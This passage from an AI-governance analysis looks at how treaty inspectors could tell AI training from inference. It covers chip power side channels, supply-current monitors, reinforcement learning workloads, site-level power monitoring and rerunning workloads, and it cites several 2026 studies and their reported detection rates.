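A proportional cap could even encourage companies to rush to finish larger models before the cutoff, because those models would receive larger allowances afterwards. The middle column is the emptiest because, apart from a review, none of these limits affects an owner who leaves the weights alone and improves everything around them. Testers could cover part of that gap by retesting every exempt model on a schedule, using the best software then available, whether or not its weights had changed.

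### Telling training from inference

All the limits on training depend on inspectors being able to detect it. Training updates the weights in a regular cycle, while inference varies with users' requests, so the two tend to differ in power use, network traffic and memory activity on the chips.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip from outside, in 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The classifier did worse when the operator disguised the training. One disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for individual weight updates raised it to at least 98%.

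*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. The monitor compares the chip's supply current with recordings made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

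These are good results for an early experiment, but he used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When the recording contained some training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure.

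Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it includes so much inference, and Kimpson does not list it among the workloads he tested. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating answers can take 70% of computing resources when the answers are long. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation took 81% of the time (not FLOP) in each training step for one model and 87% for another, but only 37% and 23% in an earlier stage of the same project. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share varies with the model, the task and the length of the answers, so inspectors cannot look for one typical pattern.

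Developers can also put generation and training on different chips, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. An inspector who watched only the generating chips would correctly conclude that they were running inference, and the evidence of training would be the new weights those chips kept receiving. A register would help detect these changes, because an exempt model that only serves customers should have the same fingerprint every day.

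Monitoring a whole site would probably not reveal post-training of an exempt model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's electricity use as one dominant training run against a background of smaller runs and fine-tuning. It compares this with a case that has the same background but inference in place of the dominant run. This is a sensible way to look for a forbidden frontier run, but post-training an exempt model would be part of the background in both cases.

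Inspectors would need several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers certificates of a chip's work, network monitoring, rerunning part of a workload and whistleblower programmes. Rerunning suits exempt models well. Inspectors could take a sample of recorded questions, run them through the registered weights and check that the answers match the recorded ones. This requires the computation to be exactly repeatable, and it cannot detect distillation, because the answers would come from the registered model.

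Most of these tools are not ready for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the detection of weight changes in memory as moderately feasible and less than three years away. It calls numerical precision an unreliable sign of training, since developers also train large models in low-precision formats. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government are two to five years away, and that less secure versions could be ready in months. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the data centres.

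Better hardware may not solve the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning and longer reasoning become more powerful. A treaty that exempted existing models would depend on that line more than most, because it would permit inference and restrict training on the same chips, with the same model.
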